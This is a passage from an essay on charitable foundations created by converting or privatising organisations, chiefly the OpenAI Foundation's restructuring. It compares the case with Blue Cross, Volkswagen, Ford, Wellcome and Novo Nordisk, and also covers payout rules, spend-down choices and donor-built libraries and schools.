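In 1996 this produced two foundations with more than $3 billion between them, the California Endowment and the smaller California HealthCare Foundation. The HealthCare Foundation held most of the WellPoint shares and had to sell them over several years, giving 80% of the proceeds to the Endowment and keeping 20%. WellPoint's share price rose during those years, so both foundations gained more than they would have from a cash sale in 1996. Neither used the shares to run WellPoint. The national Blue Cross association did not want one owner to control a company that used its name, and a voting trust limited the HealthCare Foundation's influence until it had sold enough shares.

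The amount rose from $100 million to $3 billion mostly because outsiders refused the first offer. Blue Cross's directors had a duty to the charity throughout, but that duty alone did not produce a fair price.

### New York and Maryland

In New York, a law of January 2002 allowed Empire Blue Cross and Blue Shield to become a business, and directed 95% of its value to the state and 5% to a new health foundation. The state spent most of its share on pay rises for health workers, which Governor George Pataki had agreed with their union in an election year. Consumer groups sued, arguing that the money belonged to charity, but New York's highest court rejected their case in 2005.

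Better pay for hospital staff benefits the public, and an elected legislature chose to spend the money this way, which is not true of most foundations' grants. The objection is that the state spent a lasting asset on wages it would have to keep paying after the money ran out. The case also shows that a legislature can override the rule that charitable assets stay charitable, at least for an insurer that state law created and regulated.

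CareFirst, a nonprofit insurer covering Maryland, Delaware and Washington, D.C., wanted to convert to a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint for about $1.3 billion. Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, blocked the deal in March 2003. He found that CareFirst's board had not tried hard enough to get the best price, that executives stood to receive large bonuses from the sale, and that the insurer had not shown it needed a buyer's capital. The legislature then wrote a nonprofit mission for CareFirst into law and replaced much of its board. CareFirst stayed in business as a nonprofit, so its managers' claim that it had to convert looks weak in hindsight.

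In a 2014 census for the journal *Health Affairs*, Niggel and Brandon counted 306 foundations created from conversions of American nonprofit health organizations. Together, the foundations held about $26 billion in assets in 2010. The OpenAI Foundation's shares alone were worth more than five times that amount at the end of 2025.

### Foundations created by privatisation

Charities can also be created when a government sells a state company. Lester Salamon, a scholar of nonprofits at Johns Hopkins University, studied such cases in *Philanthropication thru Privatization* (2014) and found more than 500 foundations worldwide, with over $135 billion in assets. His count also includes foundations created through health conversions or from state lottery income, cancelled debts and money that governments had recovered from corrupt officials.

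The Volkswagen Foundation is one of the best-known examples. After the Second World War nobody clearly owned Volkswagen, because the Nazi labour organisation that had built it no longer existed. The West German government and the state of Lower Saxony both claimed it, and settled in 1961 by selling 60% of the shares to the public and giving the proceeds, about a billion marks, to a new foundation for scientific research. The foundation has also received dividends on shares that Lower Saxony kept. It doesn't control the carmaker and is still one of Germany's largest private funders of research.

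The results in Italy were more mixed. A 1990 law split each savings bank into a bank and a foundation that owned its shares. Later laws pushed the foundations to sell, and many did. But the foundation in Siena kept control of its bank, Monte dei Paschi, and borrowed money to maintain its stake when the bank issued new shares. After the financial crisis the bank's share price collapsed, and the foundation lost most of its wealth.

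Salamon wanted more governments to put privatisation money into foundations. The study shows that this can work, but it covers cases in which a foundation was created, so it can't show how the same money would have done in a treasury or a public wealth fund.

The successful conversions had an independent valuation, a charity board separate from the company, a charitable purpose close to the original one, and a payment that the charity could turn into cash. OpenAI's restructuring meets some of these conditions better than others.

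### What OpenAI's nonprofit gave up

Before 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit had complete control of the business. Its board owed its duties to the mission and could put the mission ahead of investors. The board could also decide when OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. The nonprofit was also entitled to all profits above the cap on investors' returns.

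In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control and paid it in shares. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general in April 2025 to protect the nonprofit's assets. In May, after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI dropped the most disputed part of the plan and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI's later *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

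The profit rights still had to be valued. Suppose the caps came to $1 trillion in total, and OpenAI had a 5% chance of eventually paying out $6 trillion. The nonprofit's claim on the extra $5 trillion would be worth $250 billion, before discounting for the wait. If the chance were 1%, the claim would be worth $50 billion. Nobody can observe that probability, so two honest experts could disagree about the value by $200 billion.

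The only outside bid came from a group led by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival. In February 2025 the group offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and the board refused. The next month, investors valued the whole company at $300 billion, so the offer equaled about 32% of that valuation. Musk had reason to make a conversion expensive, and a high bid would do that even if the board refused it.

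### Was the price fair?

The nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued this stake at about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to buy shares later at a price set now. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the warrant pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and pays more the higher the price is above that mark. Suppose a warrant covers 100 shares at a set price of $10. If the shares are worth $20 at the end, the warrant is worth $1,000, or 50 shares. If they are worth $40, it is worth $3,000, or 75 shares. The Foundation's warrant restores some of what the nonprofit lost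 when the profit cap was removed, but outsiders can't work out how much because OpenAI's description doesn't give the number of shares.

The company's first tax filing since the restructuring is a better basis for judging the price. At the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in share rights (*OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*, Slashdot, 2026, quoting The New York Times). If the shares were 26% of the company, the shares and rights together were worth about 31% of it, close to Musk's 32%. The Foundation also kept the power to appoint the company's board, a power Musk's group wanted to buy.

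The price was not absurd by the one market test available, a rival's bid, and it was nothing like PacifiCare's. But that bid was a poor measure of the claim's value, which lay mostly in extreme success. Mowshowitz called the deal "potentially the largest theft in human history" with that case in mind.

OpenAI's case partly meets the test of independent valuation. The nonprofit's directors had their own financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. Delaware hired a separate adviser, the investment bank Moelis, to analyse the deal. California relied more on the company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes the decision not to object conditional on OpenAI's representation that the terms were financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. Neither state's document gives a value for the nonprofit's old rights. In the Blue Cross case, the price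 rose because consumer groups could dispute the figures in public.

OpenAI restructured mainly to raise capital, a stronger reason than CareFirst had. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could have sharply reduced its promised investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI had more than $665 billion in commitments for chips and data centres by July 2026.

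### One group of directors on two boards

The Foundation holds Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell its main assets or, in most cases, create other shares that can vote for directors. This is far more formal control than the California health foundations had over WellPoint.

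But most of the people using this power are the ones it is meant to control. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation had eight directors, including Sam Altman, and seven of them also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. OpenAI says the overlap keeps the mission and the business advancing together and avoids "fragmented governance".

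Suppose OpenAI Group wants to issue a large number of new shares to pay for data centres. Its directors might think this is good for the company. The Foundation's directors should ask whether the extra growth is worth the charity owning a smaller percentage of the company, and perhaps bargain for something in return. But seven of the eight directors serve on both boards, so nobody is really in a position to bargain. California addresses this with annual training on the two sets of duties for directors who serve on both boards. The company's own chief compliance officer provides the training together with outside lawyers.

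Both states also asked for slightly less overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's within a year. Delaware wanted at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, to be off the company's board. California wanted at least one other *current* director to switch to serving only on the Foundation's board, so a newcomer would not count. In July 2026 OpenAI added two bankers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to its boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. If Christiano serves only there, Delaware's condition is met, but it is unclear whether any of the original eight had moved by the late-October deadline. If none had moved or left, nine of the eleven Foundation directors would still sit on both boards.

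Critics doubt that such a board would ever overrule the company. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. In one counterexample, the nonprofit's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but it could not uphold the decision. Altman returned within days, after most employees threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

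A fully separate board would also have drawbacks. The California foundations were independent of WellPoint partly because they gave up any say in how it was run. OpenAI's nonprofit exists to make AI safe as well as to give money away, and directors without inside knowledge of the company would find it hard to judge whether a new model is safe. If most directors served only on the Foundation's board and a few served on both, the Foundation would have kept that knowledge without letting the company's directors control the vote.

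### What Delaware and California can enforce

The two attorneys general concentrated on safety. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. Kolter's committee belongs to the Foundation and can stop the release of a model, even one within the company's own risk limits. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, called the committee's role important and challenging, and wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level.

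To protect the charity, the conditions also require the company to give the Foundation reasonable access to its models, research and staff without charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year. California's attorney general must be able to meet members of a Foundation committee twice a year and the company's senior managers every quarter.

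The weak point is that the Foundation can give up control. Under California's memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to part with the Class N shares. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission for the company or the loss of its own right to appoint directors. The memorandum gives the state no veto, so an attorney general who objected would have to use general charity law and might have three weeks to prepare a case against one of the richest companies in the world. The Foundation would, however, have to pay for the state's experts.

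Musk sued to undo the conversion and lost in May 2026, when a jury found that he had filed too late (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The judge dismissed the case on that ground, so the court did not decide whether the nonprofit had received enough.

### A purpose as wide as humanity

Health conversions gave courts a fairly simple test of purpose, because money from a health plan should pay for health. The OpenAI Foundation and the company share the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, so the Foundation's stated purpose is very close to the original. But that mission is so broad that almost any grant would fit it, and a court would struggle to find that one did not.

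When the restructuring closed, the OpenAI Foundation promised $25 billion for curing diseases and what it calls AI resilience, meaning protection against the risks of AI, but set no deadline. It now lists a third programme, for civil society and philanthropy. By December 2026 it had approved about $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report.

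Disease research is a good cause, and AI may make it much more productive. But the nonprofit's early donors were funding the safe development of AI by an organisation that did not need to earn a profit, and disease research fits that purpose less clearly. The Foundation serves the original purpose mainly through its control of the company. If that control turns out to be nominal, even generous funding for medical research would only partly make up for the loss.

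A grant from the OpenAI Foundation that helps charities use AI may also bring OpenAI customers. A health foundation with no shares in an insurer would not have this commercial interest in its grants. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition EyesOnOpenAI, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". The Foundation could answer part of that criticism by publishing a rule that grantees may use any company's models.

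### Shares that are hard to spend

The nonprofit had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025. A year later it was the largest charity in the United States by assets, but nearly all of its wealth was in one company whose shares did not trade on a stock exchange. Its value has risen since:

| Date | Shares | Share rights | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $130 billion | not included | OpenAI's figure for 26% |
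| End of 2025 | $140.2 billion | $26.8 billion | Tax filing |
| February 2026 | over $180 billion | not stated | OpenAI's figure after a funding round |
| November 2026 | about $260 billion | not included | Estimate from a $1.25 trillion valuation |

The February figure, from OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone*, is the company's latest. It equals about 21% of the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in March, so new shares had already reduced the Foundation's percentage. At November's valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 21% stake would be worth about $260 billion. The true figure is probably a little lower, because OpenAI has issued more shares since.

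None of these figures is the price the Foundation would get if it sold. The November investors paid $11 billion for less than 1% of the company, and a buyer for a fifth of it would want a discount. The value could also fall quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion from September to November, and its quarterly performance was almost 20% below its internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) and related coverage.

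Taylor, who chairs both boards, argues that the restructuring gives the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". This is a fair point, because under the cap the nonprofit might have waited decades for investors to receive their full return, whereas it can now sell shares as soon as it finds a buyer. Taking cash for its whole claim in 2025 would have been safer, as it was for the Volkswagen Foundation, but OpenAI could not have paid $130 billion, and the nonprofit would have missed the doubling in value that followed.

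The California HealthCare Foundation managed the same risk with a schedule that forced it to sell its shares. The published conditions for OpenAI include no such schedule. OpenAI plans to list on the stock market in 2027, which would make selling much easier, and the OpenAI Foundation could sell ordinary shares without losing the Class N shares that give it control, so it has less reason to keep all its shares than the foundation in Siena had. But a large sale could push down the share price just when the company needs to raise money, and most of the directors who would decide on a sale also sit on the company's board.

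## How a foundation invests, how fast it spends and how long it lasts

A charity's shares help nobody until the charity gives away the dividends or the money from selling shares. The OpenAI Foundation ended 2025 with shares and share rights worth $167 billion and gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, according to Slashdot. That is about 0.02% of its wealth, whereas a 5% payout would have been more than $8 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, because the charity received its stake only at the end of October.

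Its giving has grown quickly since then. IT之家 reported $1 billion in commitments for the eight months before December 2026. That pace amounts to $1.5 billion a year, or roughly 0.6% of the $260 billion its shares were probably worth in November. At that rate, it would take about 17 years to reach the $25 billion it has promised, even if every grant counted towards that sum.

### Where the first grants went

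The earliest grants went to small local groups. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes a first round of $40.5 million for 208 community organisations, which could spend the money as they liked, and a further $9.5 million for groups that already use AI. Nearly 3,000 organisations applied. One recipient, the organising network PICO California, belongs to the coalition campaigning against OpenAI's restructuring. PICO California's director told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the $450,000 grant came with no limits on advocacy beyond the usual ones for charities.

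A second round gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits in October 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) says the recipients may use any company's AI tools or none, which partly answers the worry that the grants would win customers for OpenAI.

The science grants are larger. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announced more than $125 million for datasets that any researcher can use. One project, CTD Commons, will try to acquire and publish the files of failed drug programmes, including correspondence with the American drug regulator. Companies normally keep these files private, so other teams repeat the same mistakes.

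The Foundation has some good reasons for starting slowly. Its unlisted shares are hard to turn into cash quickly, as Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world's richest charities. Now what?* (2026) points out. It also had to hire people. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) named the heads of its main programmes only in March, when the Foundation was still looking for an executive director. Experienced grantmakers have taken years to reach this scale. Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker, first directed more than $1 billion in a year in 2025, more than a decade after it began.

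Critics accept little of this. Don Howard, who runs a California foundation, told the Chronicle that the first grants were "an embarrassingly small amount of money" given OpenAI's resources. Catherine Bracy of the nonprofit TechEquity called the Foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", whether it spends $50 million or $50 billion. Howard's objection would be much weaker if the Foundation had to pay out 5% a year, as most large American foundations must. Faster spending would not answer Bracy's objection, which is about who controls the money.

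### The American rules of 1969

The payout rule came out of a fight over family companies. Suppose a family gives its foundation $100 million of shares in the family business. The family takes a tax deduction and keeps control of the business through the foundation. If the shares pay a 1% dividend, charity gets at most $1 million a year.

Wright Patman, a Texas congressman, began collecting evidence of such arrangements in 1961. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *From Populist Crusade to Comprehensive Regulation* reports that he found families whose foundations served only their own private benefit, and that he complained that tax-exempt money left ordinary households to carry more of the tax burden. It adds that in 1965 the Treasury cleared most foundations of wrongdoing but confirmed that some insiders did business with their own foundations and that some foundations built up wealth while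 giving away little or nothing. Congress passed the Tax Reform Act in 1969. Caplin & Drysdale's *The 1969 Private Foundation Law* argues that the concerns behind the act were more than two decades old and that its core restrictions had solid reasons, although many foundations saw it as a sudden punishment.

The act bans nearly all sales, loans and other dealings between a private foundation and its donors or managers, even at a fair price. It also requires foundations to spend. According to HistPhil (2020), a blog on the history of philanthropy, the Treasury had recommended that grantmaking foundations distribute at least a set percentage of their investment assets, even when this was more than their income. Without that condition, the foundation in the example could pass on only its 1% dividend and still have spent everything it earned. The original act used a more complicated formula, and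 Congress settled on 5% in 1976, though *Foundations can outlive their charitable missions* (Adam, 2026) dates the 5% rate to 1969.

Another rule limits how much of one business a foundation may own. Together, the foundation, its donors, its managers and their families may usually own up to 20% of the voting stock, according to the Longterm Wiki's summary of the tax authority's guidance. If the donor's family has 12%, the foundation may hold 8%. The limit rises to 35% if an unrelated outsider controls the business, and a foundation may always hold up to 2%. The rule mostly affected the largest foundations, as HistPhil notes.

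None of this binds the OpenAI Foundation, which despite its name is legally a public charity. That category is meant for organisations with broad public support or a public function, such as hospitals, and Congress assumed they needed less policing. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it still qualifies after the restructuring.

Reclassifying the OpenAI Foundation as a private foundation would speed up its grants, but after a grace period it would also have to give up its power to appoint OpenAI's board. The tax rules cap a private foundation's share of a company's voting stock, which they measure mainly by the power to elect directors. The Foundation's special shares give it the sole right to appoint the board, which would put it far over the cap. Some of its critics want it to spend more and also to keep firm control over AI safety, and reclassification would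 weaken that control. A payout rule written for this one charity, by Congress or in a new agreement with the state attorneys general, would raise its spending without taking away its power over the board.

### Ford, Wellcome and Novo Nordisk

Other charities have started out with nearly all their money in one company, and they made quite different choices.

By the late 1940s the Ford Foundation owned almost nine-tenths of the Ford Motor Company, but its shares carried no votes because the Ford family had kept the voting rights. The foundation sold about a fifth of its holding in 1956, in what was then the largest stock market flotation in American history, and sold its last Ford shares in 1974. The sales made it independent, and in 1976 Henry Ford II, grandson of the company's founder, resigned from its board with a letter complaining that it showed too little regard for the capitalism that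 had funded it. Selling the shares did not protect the foundation from overspending. It gave away more than it earned for much of the 1960s, share prices then slumped, and by 1974 it had lost roughly half its value. It has since recovered and now holds about $16 billion.

The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, owned all of the drug company that Henry Wellcome left it in 1936. It sold about a quarter of the shares in 1986 and more in 1992, and in 1995 it accepted a takeover offer from a rival, Glaxo, for most of what remained. The company's managers opposed the takeover, and the merged firm cut thousands of jobs. But the charity used its stake in a company worth about £1 billion at its flotation to build a varied portfolio worth roughly £37 billion in 2024, and it is now one of the largest private funders of medical research in the world.

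The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark kept control of Novo Nordisk, the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. It owns about 28% of the company but holds about 77% of the votes. Wegovy and a related diabetes drug made the foundation the richest charitable foundation in the world, with assets of just over 1,000 billion kroner (about $150 billion) at the end of 2024. It would have missed most of that gain if it had sold early, as Wellcome did. But Novo Nordisk's share price fell by about two-thirds between the middle of 2024 and the end of 2025. The foundation also spends slowly. It awarded about 10 billion kroner in 2024, or 1% of its assets, and Danish law, unlike American law, sets no minimum.

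People who compare OpenAI with Novo Nordisk often mention the Danish foundation's independent board and its large, predictable grants, as the Chronicle did in January 2026. That board is now less independent. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk's share price fell, the foundation pushed to replace almost all of the company's board, as a controlling owner is supposed to do when a company is in trouble. Seven directors left, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became chair of the company, so the same person now heads both boards, as at OpenAI.

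Research on Danish firms suggests that foundations make patient owners. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues found that companies owned by foundations borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than other companies. Earlier work by Thomsen and Rose found that they were about as profitable as other companies. Foundation ownership may not be the cause of these differences, because founders choose which companies to leave to a foundation and may choose the sturdier ones. A company that survives longer also isn't necessarily a better source of grants. The foundation in Siena, for example, held on to its bank for years and lost most of its money.

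OpenAI's charity can sell ordinary shares and keep control of the company, so it could adopt the Danish voting arrangement without keeping its investments as concentrated. The coalition EyesOnOpenAI is pressing the charity to diversify in case AI valuations fall.

### Lasting forever or spending everything

Once a foundation has turned its shares into safer assets, it still has to decide how long the money should last. If a fund worth *F* earns a real return *r* and is to be empty after *n* years, it can pay out the same amount each year:

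yearly payment = *F* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

For a fund of $100 billion that earns 5% after inflation, this gives:

| Closing date | Yearly payment | Total paid by then |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 years | $13.0 billion | $130 billion |
| After 20 years | $8.0 billion | $160 billion |
| After 50 years | $5.5 billion | $274 billion |
| Never | $5.0 billion | no limit |

A foundation that plans to close in 20 years can give 60% more each year than one that plans to last forever. Planning to last forever instead of 50 years reduces annual giving only slightly, which may be part of why so few founders set a closing date.

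Julius Rosenwald, who made a fortune from the retailer Sears, Roebuck, argued in a 1929 essay that society's problems change and that foundations should have limited lives. He required his own fund, best known for helping to build schools for Black children in the segregated South, to close within 25 years of his death. It closed in 1948, 16 years after he died. Having a closing date did not protect the fund from a market crash in the meantime. Most of its wealth was in Sears shares, which lost more than nine-tenths of their value between 1929 and 1932, and it needed help from other foundations to pay grants it had already promised.

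The Gates Foundation is the largest foundation to set a closing date. In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that it would spend about $200 billion, including nearly all of his remaining fortune, and close at the end of 2045. It had previously planned to close some decades after its founders' deaths. It now spends about $9 billion a year, or roughly 12% of the $77.6 billion in assets that Vox reports, and it can sustain this only because Gates will keep adding money. According to Adam, Warren Buffett said in July 2026 that he or his estate would give another $140 billion to his children's foundations by the end of 2034, and he wants the foundations to spend all their money within a decade of his death.

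In 1969, American senators considered a compulsory limit on how long foundations could last. One proposal would have ended a foundation's tax exemption after 40 years, though the foundation could have continued as a taxpayer. A survey of 85 wealthy donors found that a limit would make them much less willing to create foundations. The finding is plausible, though donors had an interest in opposing a limit. It suggests that a closing date works better as a founder's choice, or as a condition of a deal like OpenAI's, than as a general law.

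The best argument for a permanent foundation is that some needs never end, and a university or a disease surveillance network can plan better if its funder will still exist in 30 years. But a foundation with no end date can come to treat its own survival as its purpose.

### Franklin's two hundred years

Benjamin Franklin planned an experiment in patient giving that would last two hundred years. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, about $4,400 at the time. The cities were to lend the money at 5% interest to young married tradesmen who had finished an apprenticeship and needed tools or a workshop. Franklin expected each fund to reach £131,000 after a hundred years. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another hundred years, after which he expected it to reach about £4 million.

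Franklin's arithmetic was right (£1,000 at 5% for a hundred years is £131,501), but neither city earned 5%. After a century Boston had about $391,000, a return of around 4.6% a year, and Philadelphia had about $90,000, or 3%. That gap of about one and a half percentage points left Boston with more than four times as much as Philadelphia. After the second century, Boston's fund held roughly $5 million and Philadelphia's a little over $2 million. Franklin had hoped for the equivalent of about $18 million in each.

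The funds' original purpose became outdated long before the money was spent. Factories replaced small workshops during the nineteenth century and few young men served the kind of apprenticeship Franklin had in mind, so the funds had trouble finding borrowers. Boston's managers put much of the money into an insurance company's investment accounts instead, which is a large part of why Boston's fund grew faster. It grew fastest while making few of the loans Franklin wanted. At the end of the first century, Boston used most of the proceeds to found a technical school, which still trains people for skilled trades and is probably closer to his aim than any loan would have been by then.

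### When a purpose goes out of date

Courts can change a charity's purpose under *cy pres*, but the trustees must usually show that the original purpose has become impossible or impractical. Many American states now also allow a change if the purpose has become wasteful. The state attorney general can support or oppose the trustees' proposed substitute, and a judge decides.

A court can't change a gift's purpose merely because that purpose is second-rate. La Verne Noyes, a Chicago windmill manufacturer, left money in 1919 for scholarships for American soldiers of the First World War and their descendants. He ruled out discrimination by race, sex or religion, which was unusually open for the time. But the descent requirement now excludes most families who arrived in the United States after that war, many of them from Asia, Latin America or Africa. Adam, who tells the story, points out that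 no court can widen the scholarships, because plenty of eligible students still apply.

Having too much money does not count as a reason to change a trust's terms either. Beryl Buck died in 1975 and left oil shares worth about $10 million for the needy and other good causes in Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the United States. Four years later, Shell bought the oil company, which raised the bequest's value to more than $250 million. The foundation that managed it asked to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby, and in 1986 a judge refused. Results also vary from case to case. The Hershey trust, which supports a boarding school, got permission to spend $50 million on a medical school in 1963, but in 1999 it failed to get permission for a $25 million teacher-training centre.

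The Buck case matters most for AI, because a charity that owns AI shares could also become 25 times richer in a few years. A narrow purpose, such as retraining the office workers of one city, might leave it with money it could not legally use. The OpenAI Foundation has the opposite problem, because its purpose is so broad that it would never need updating. A founder could choose something in between, with specific programmes that expire after ten years and a named outside body that must approve their replacements.

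### Whether to wait

Every foundation weighs giving now against giving more later, but a charity that owns part of an AI company has more to gain or lose by waiting. In the forum post *$1 billion is not enough*, Davidmanheim (2026) argues that the OpenAI Foundation should spend tens of billions of dollars a year whatever happens to AI. If OpenAI simply keeps growing, a 5% payout will never catch up with the rise in its share price. If OpenAI builds AI that transforms the economy, the world will become so rich that the Foundation's later grants will hardly matter. If the boom is a bubble, the Foundation should sell while prices are high.

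Michael Townsend replied that the growth scenario instead favors waiting, since many grant recipients would choose $10,000 in six years over $100 today. Davidmanheim answered that growth this fast would leave plenty for both giving now and giving later. Suppose the Foundation starts with $150 billion, its shares rise a hundredfold in six years, and it gives away $20 billion at the end of each year. It would finish with about $13 trillion instead of $15 trillion, and would find it far harder to spend that money well than to spend the first $20 billion well.

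The bubble scenario is a reason to sell shares, but not to spend the proceeds quickly. The Foundation could sell shares tomorrow, put the money in government bonds and give it away over ten years. This would protect the proceeds from a crash in AI stocks and allow time to hire good staff. The main argument against doing this with at least part of the stake is that selling could lower OpenAI's share price.

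The claim that later grants will hardly matter is the weakest of the three. It assumes that the wealth AI creates will reach everyone without help. If AI replaces most paid work and the gains stay with shareholders, people will need the Foundation's money more than they do today, and that is when its shares will be worth the most.

Waiting to spend does more good only if the Foundation's shares grow faster than the cost of good opportunities, and nobody knows either rate. Davidmanheim puts the cost of saving a life through the best health charities at around $5,000, so $100 million saves about 20,000 lives now. Suppose the Foundation waits six years and its shares quadruple, giving it $400 million. If saving a life then costs $10,000, the money saves 40,000 people. If it costs $30,000 because AI and economic growth have already solved the cheap problems, the money saves only about 13,000.

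How fast a foundation should spend also depends on what the grant is for. Money for protection against dangerous AI or engineered diseases is useful only before the danger arrives. Scientific data also needs early funding, because it can take years to collect. Mahajan and Trefethen expect many of the remaining medical breakthroughs to need new observations as well as better models, and a study that follows patients for five years takes five years however much money a funder has later. Income for people who lose their jobs can wait until they lose them, though somebody has to keep the money safe until then. On this view, the Foundation should spend heavily now on safety and data, and sell shares steadily to build a reserve for spending that can wait.

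Tobias Häberli, another participant in the forum discussion, thought $1 billion was a reasonable first-year target for a new foundation and suggested a public promise to reach 5% of assets by 2028. At November's valuation, that would be about $13 billion a year, more than the Gates Foundation spends. To keep such a promise, the directors would have to approve large, regular share sales. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the restructuring, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company whose shares they would be selling.

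## Schools, libraries and health services built by donors and states

A foundation or public fund can pay people directly or build them a service such as a school or a clinic. Donors and governments have built services on a large scale since the nineteenth century, and economists have used old census and death records to estimate the effects of some of them.

### When a service does more than cash

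Equal cash payments are a sensible starting point, because people usually know what they need better than a distant board does. In OpenResearch's trial of $1,000 a month, recipients spent more on food, rent and transport, all of which were already sold nearby. Cash helps less when nobody sells what people need. If a fund had $100,000 a year for a district of 1,000 people with no clinic, it could pay each person $100, which might cover a bus to the city and one consultation. Or it could rent two rooms and employ a nurse, which no family could do with its own payments. The residents could pool their money, but someone would have to organise them and deal with those who would rather keep their share, roughly as a local government does.

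A service also has an advantage when many people share the benefit. One copy of a book can serve fifty readers. Treating one person for an infectious disease protects neighbours who paid nothing, so people who buy treatment only for themselves will buy too little of it.

Cash payments can't produce skilled staff quickly either. If a region has ten doctors and every resident receives cash for medical care, the doctors may raise their fees. A programme that trains or attracts an eleventh doctor adds care that the payments would not.

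A service doesn't help people who live too far away or whom the staff refuse to serve. Its managers may also choose badly what to provide, and a family that would rather have groceries than a library can't exchange one for the other.

### Carnegie's libraries

The steel manufacturer Andrew Carnegie paid for library buildings and left almost everything else to the towns that requested them. Karger (2021), in *Essays on the Measurement of Income in Economic Analysis*, counts 1,618 of these libraries in the United States, funded between 1890 and 1921. Wikipedia's *Carnegie library* gives a worldwide total of 2,509, built at a cost of $56.2 million. A town had to provide the site and spend at least 10% of the grant on the library every year. Carnegie usually gave about $2 per resident, so a town of 5,000 people might receive $10,000 for its library and have to spend at least $1,000 a year on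 it, matching his contribution within ten years.

Karger estimates the effect on children by linking men in the 1940 census to their childhood records and comparing brothers, since a younger brother had more of his childhood left when the library opened. A library added 0.10 years of schooling, or about 18 school days. It did not change wages, but it raised income from other sources by 4%, as more of the children became farm owners, clerks or technicians instead of labourers. As checks, Karger tested college libraries, which children mostly couldn't use, and moved the date of each grant twenty years earlier or later, and found no effect in either case.

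*Knowledge Access* (Berkes and Nencka, 2020) compares towns that built a library with towns that qualified and applied for a grant but never built one. Patenting in the library towns rose by 7 to 11% over the next twenty years. Towns that applied are a better comparison than towns that never wanted a library, but those that abandoned the project may have been short of money or divided in ways that also discouraged inventors.

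Carnegie Libraries Iowa counts 225 American communities that turned down an offer of a Carnegie library. Some refused because voters would not accept the yearly tax needed to run it, and others because unions remembered the violent strike of 1892 at Carnegie's Homestead steelworks. Many of the libraries that opened had handsome buildings but few other resources. The economist Alvin Johnson visited about a hundred for the Carnegie Corporation, Carnegie's grantmaking foundation, and reported that they often lacked trained librarians. The Corporation stopped offering money for new libraries in 1917.

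Libraries in much of the South also refused Black readers. Atlanta's Carnegie library opened in 1902 and turned away Black residents, whose taxes helped maintain it. They had to wait until 1921 for a separate branch.

### Rosenwald's schools

Julius Rosenwald's school programme was designed for Black people in the rural South, whom local government deliberately neglected. Most could not vote, and white county boards controlled school money. Even in 1930, for every dollar per head that the average county spent on salaries in white schools, it spent 39 cents in Black ones. Rosenwald and Booker T. Washington, head of the Tuskegee Institute, a Black college in Alabama, began with six schools near the college in about 1913. According to *The Impact of Rosenwald Schools on Black Achievement* (Aaronson and Mazumder, 2009), the programme had helped build almost 5,000 schools by 1932, with room for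 about 36% of the South's rural Black school-age children.

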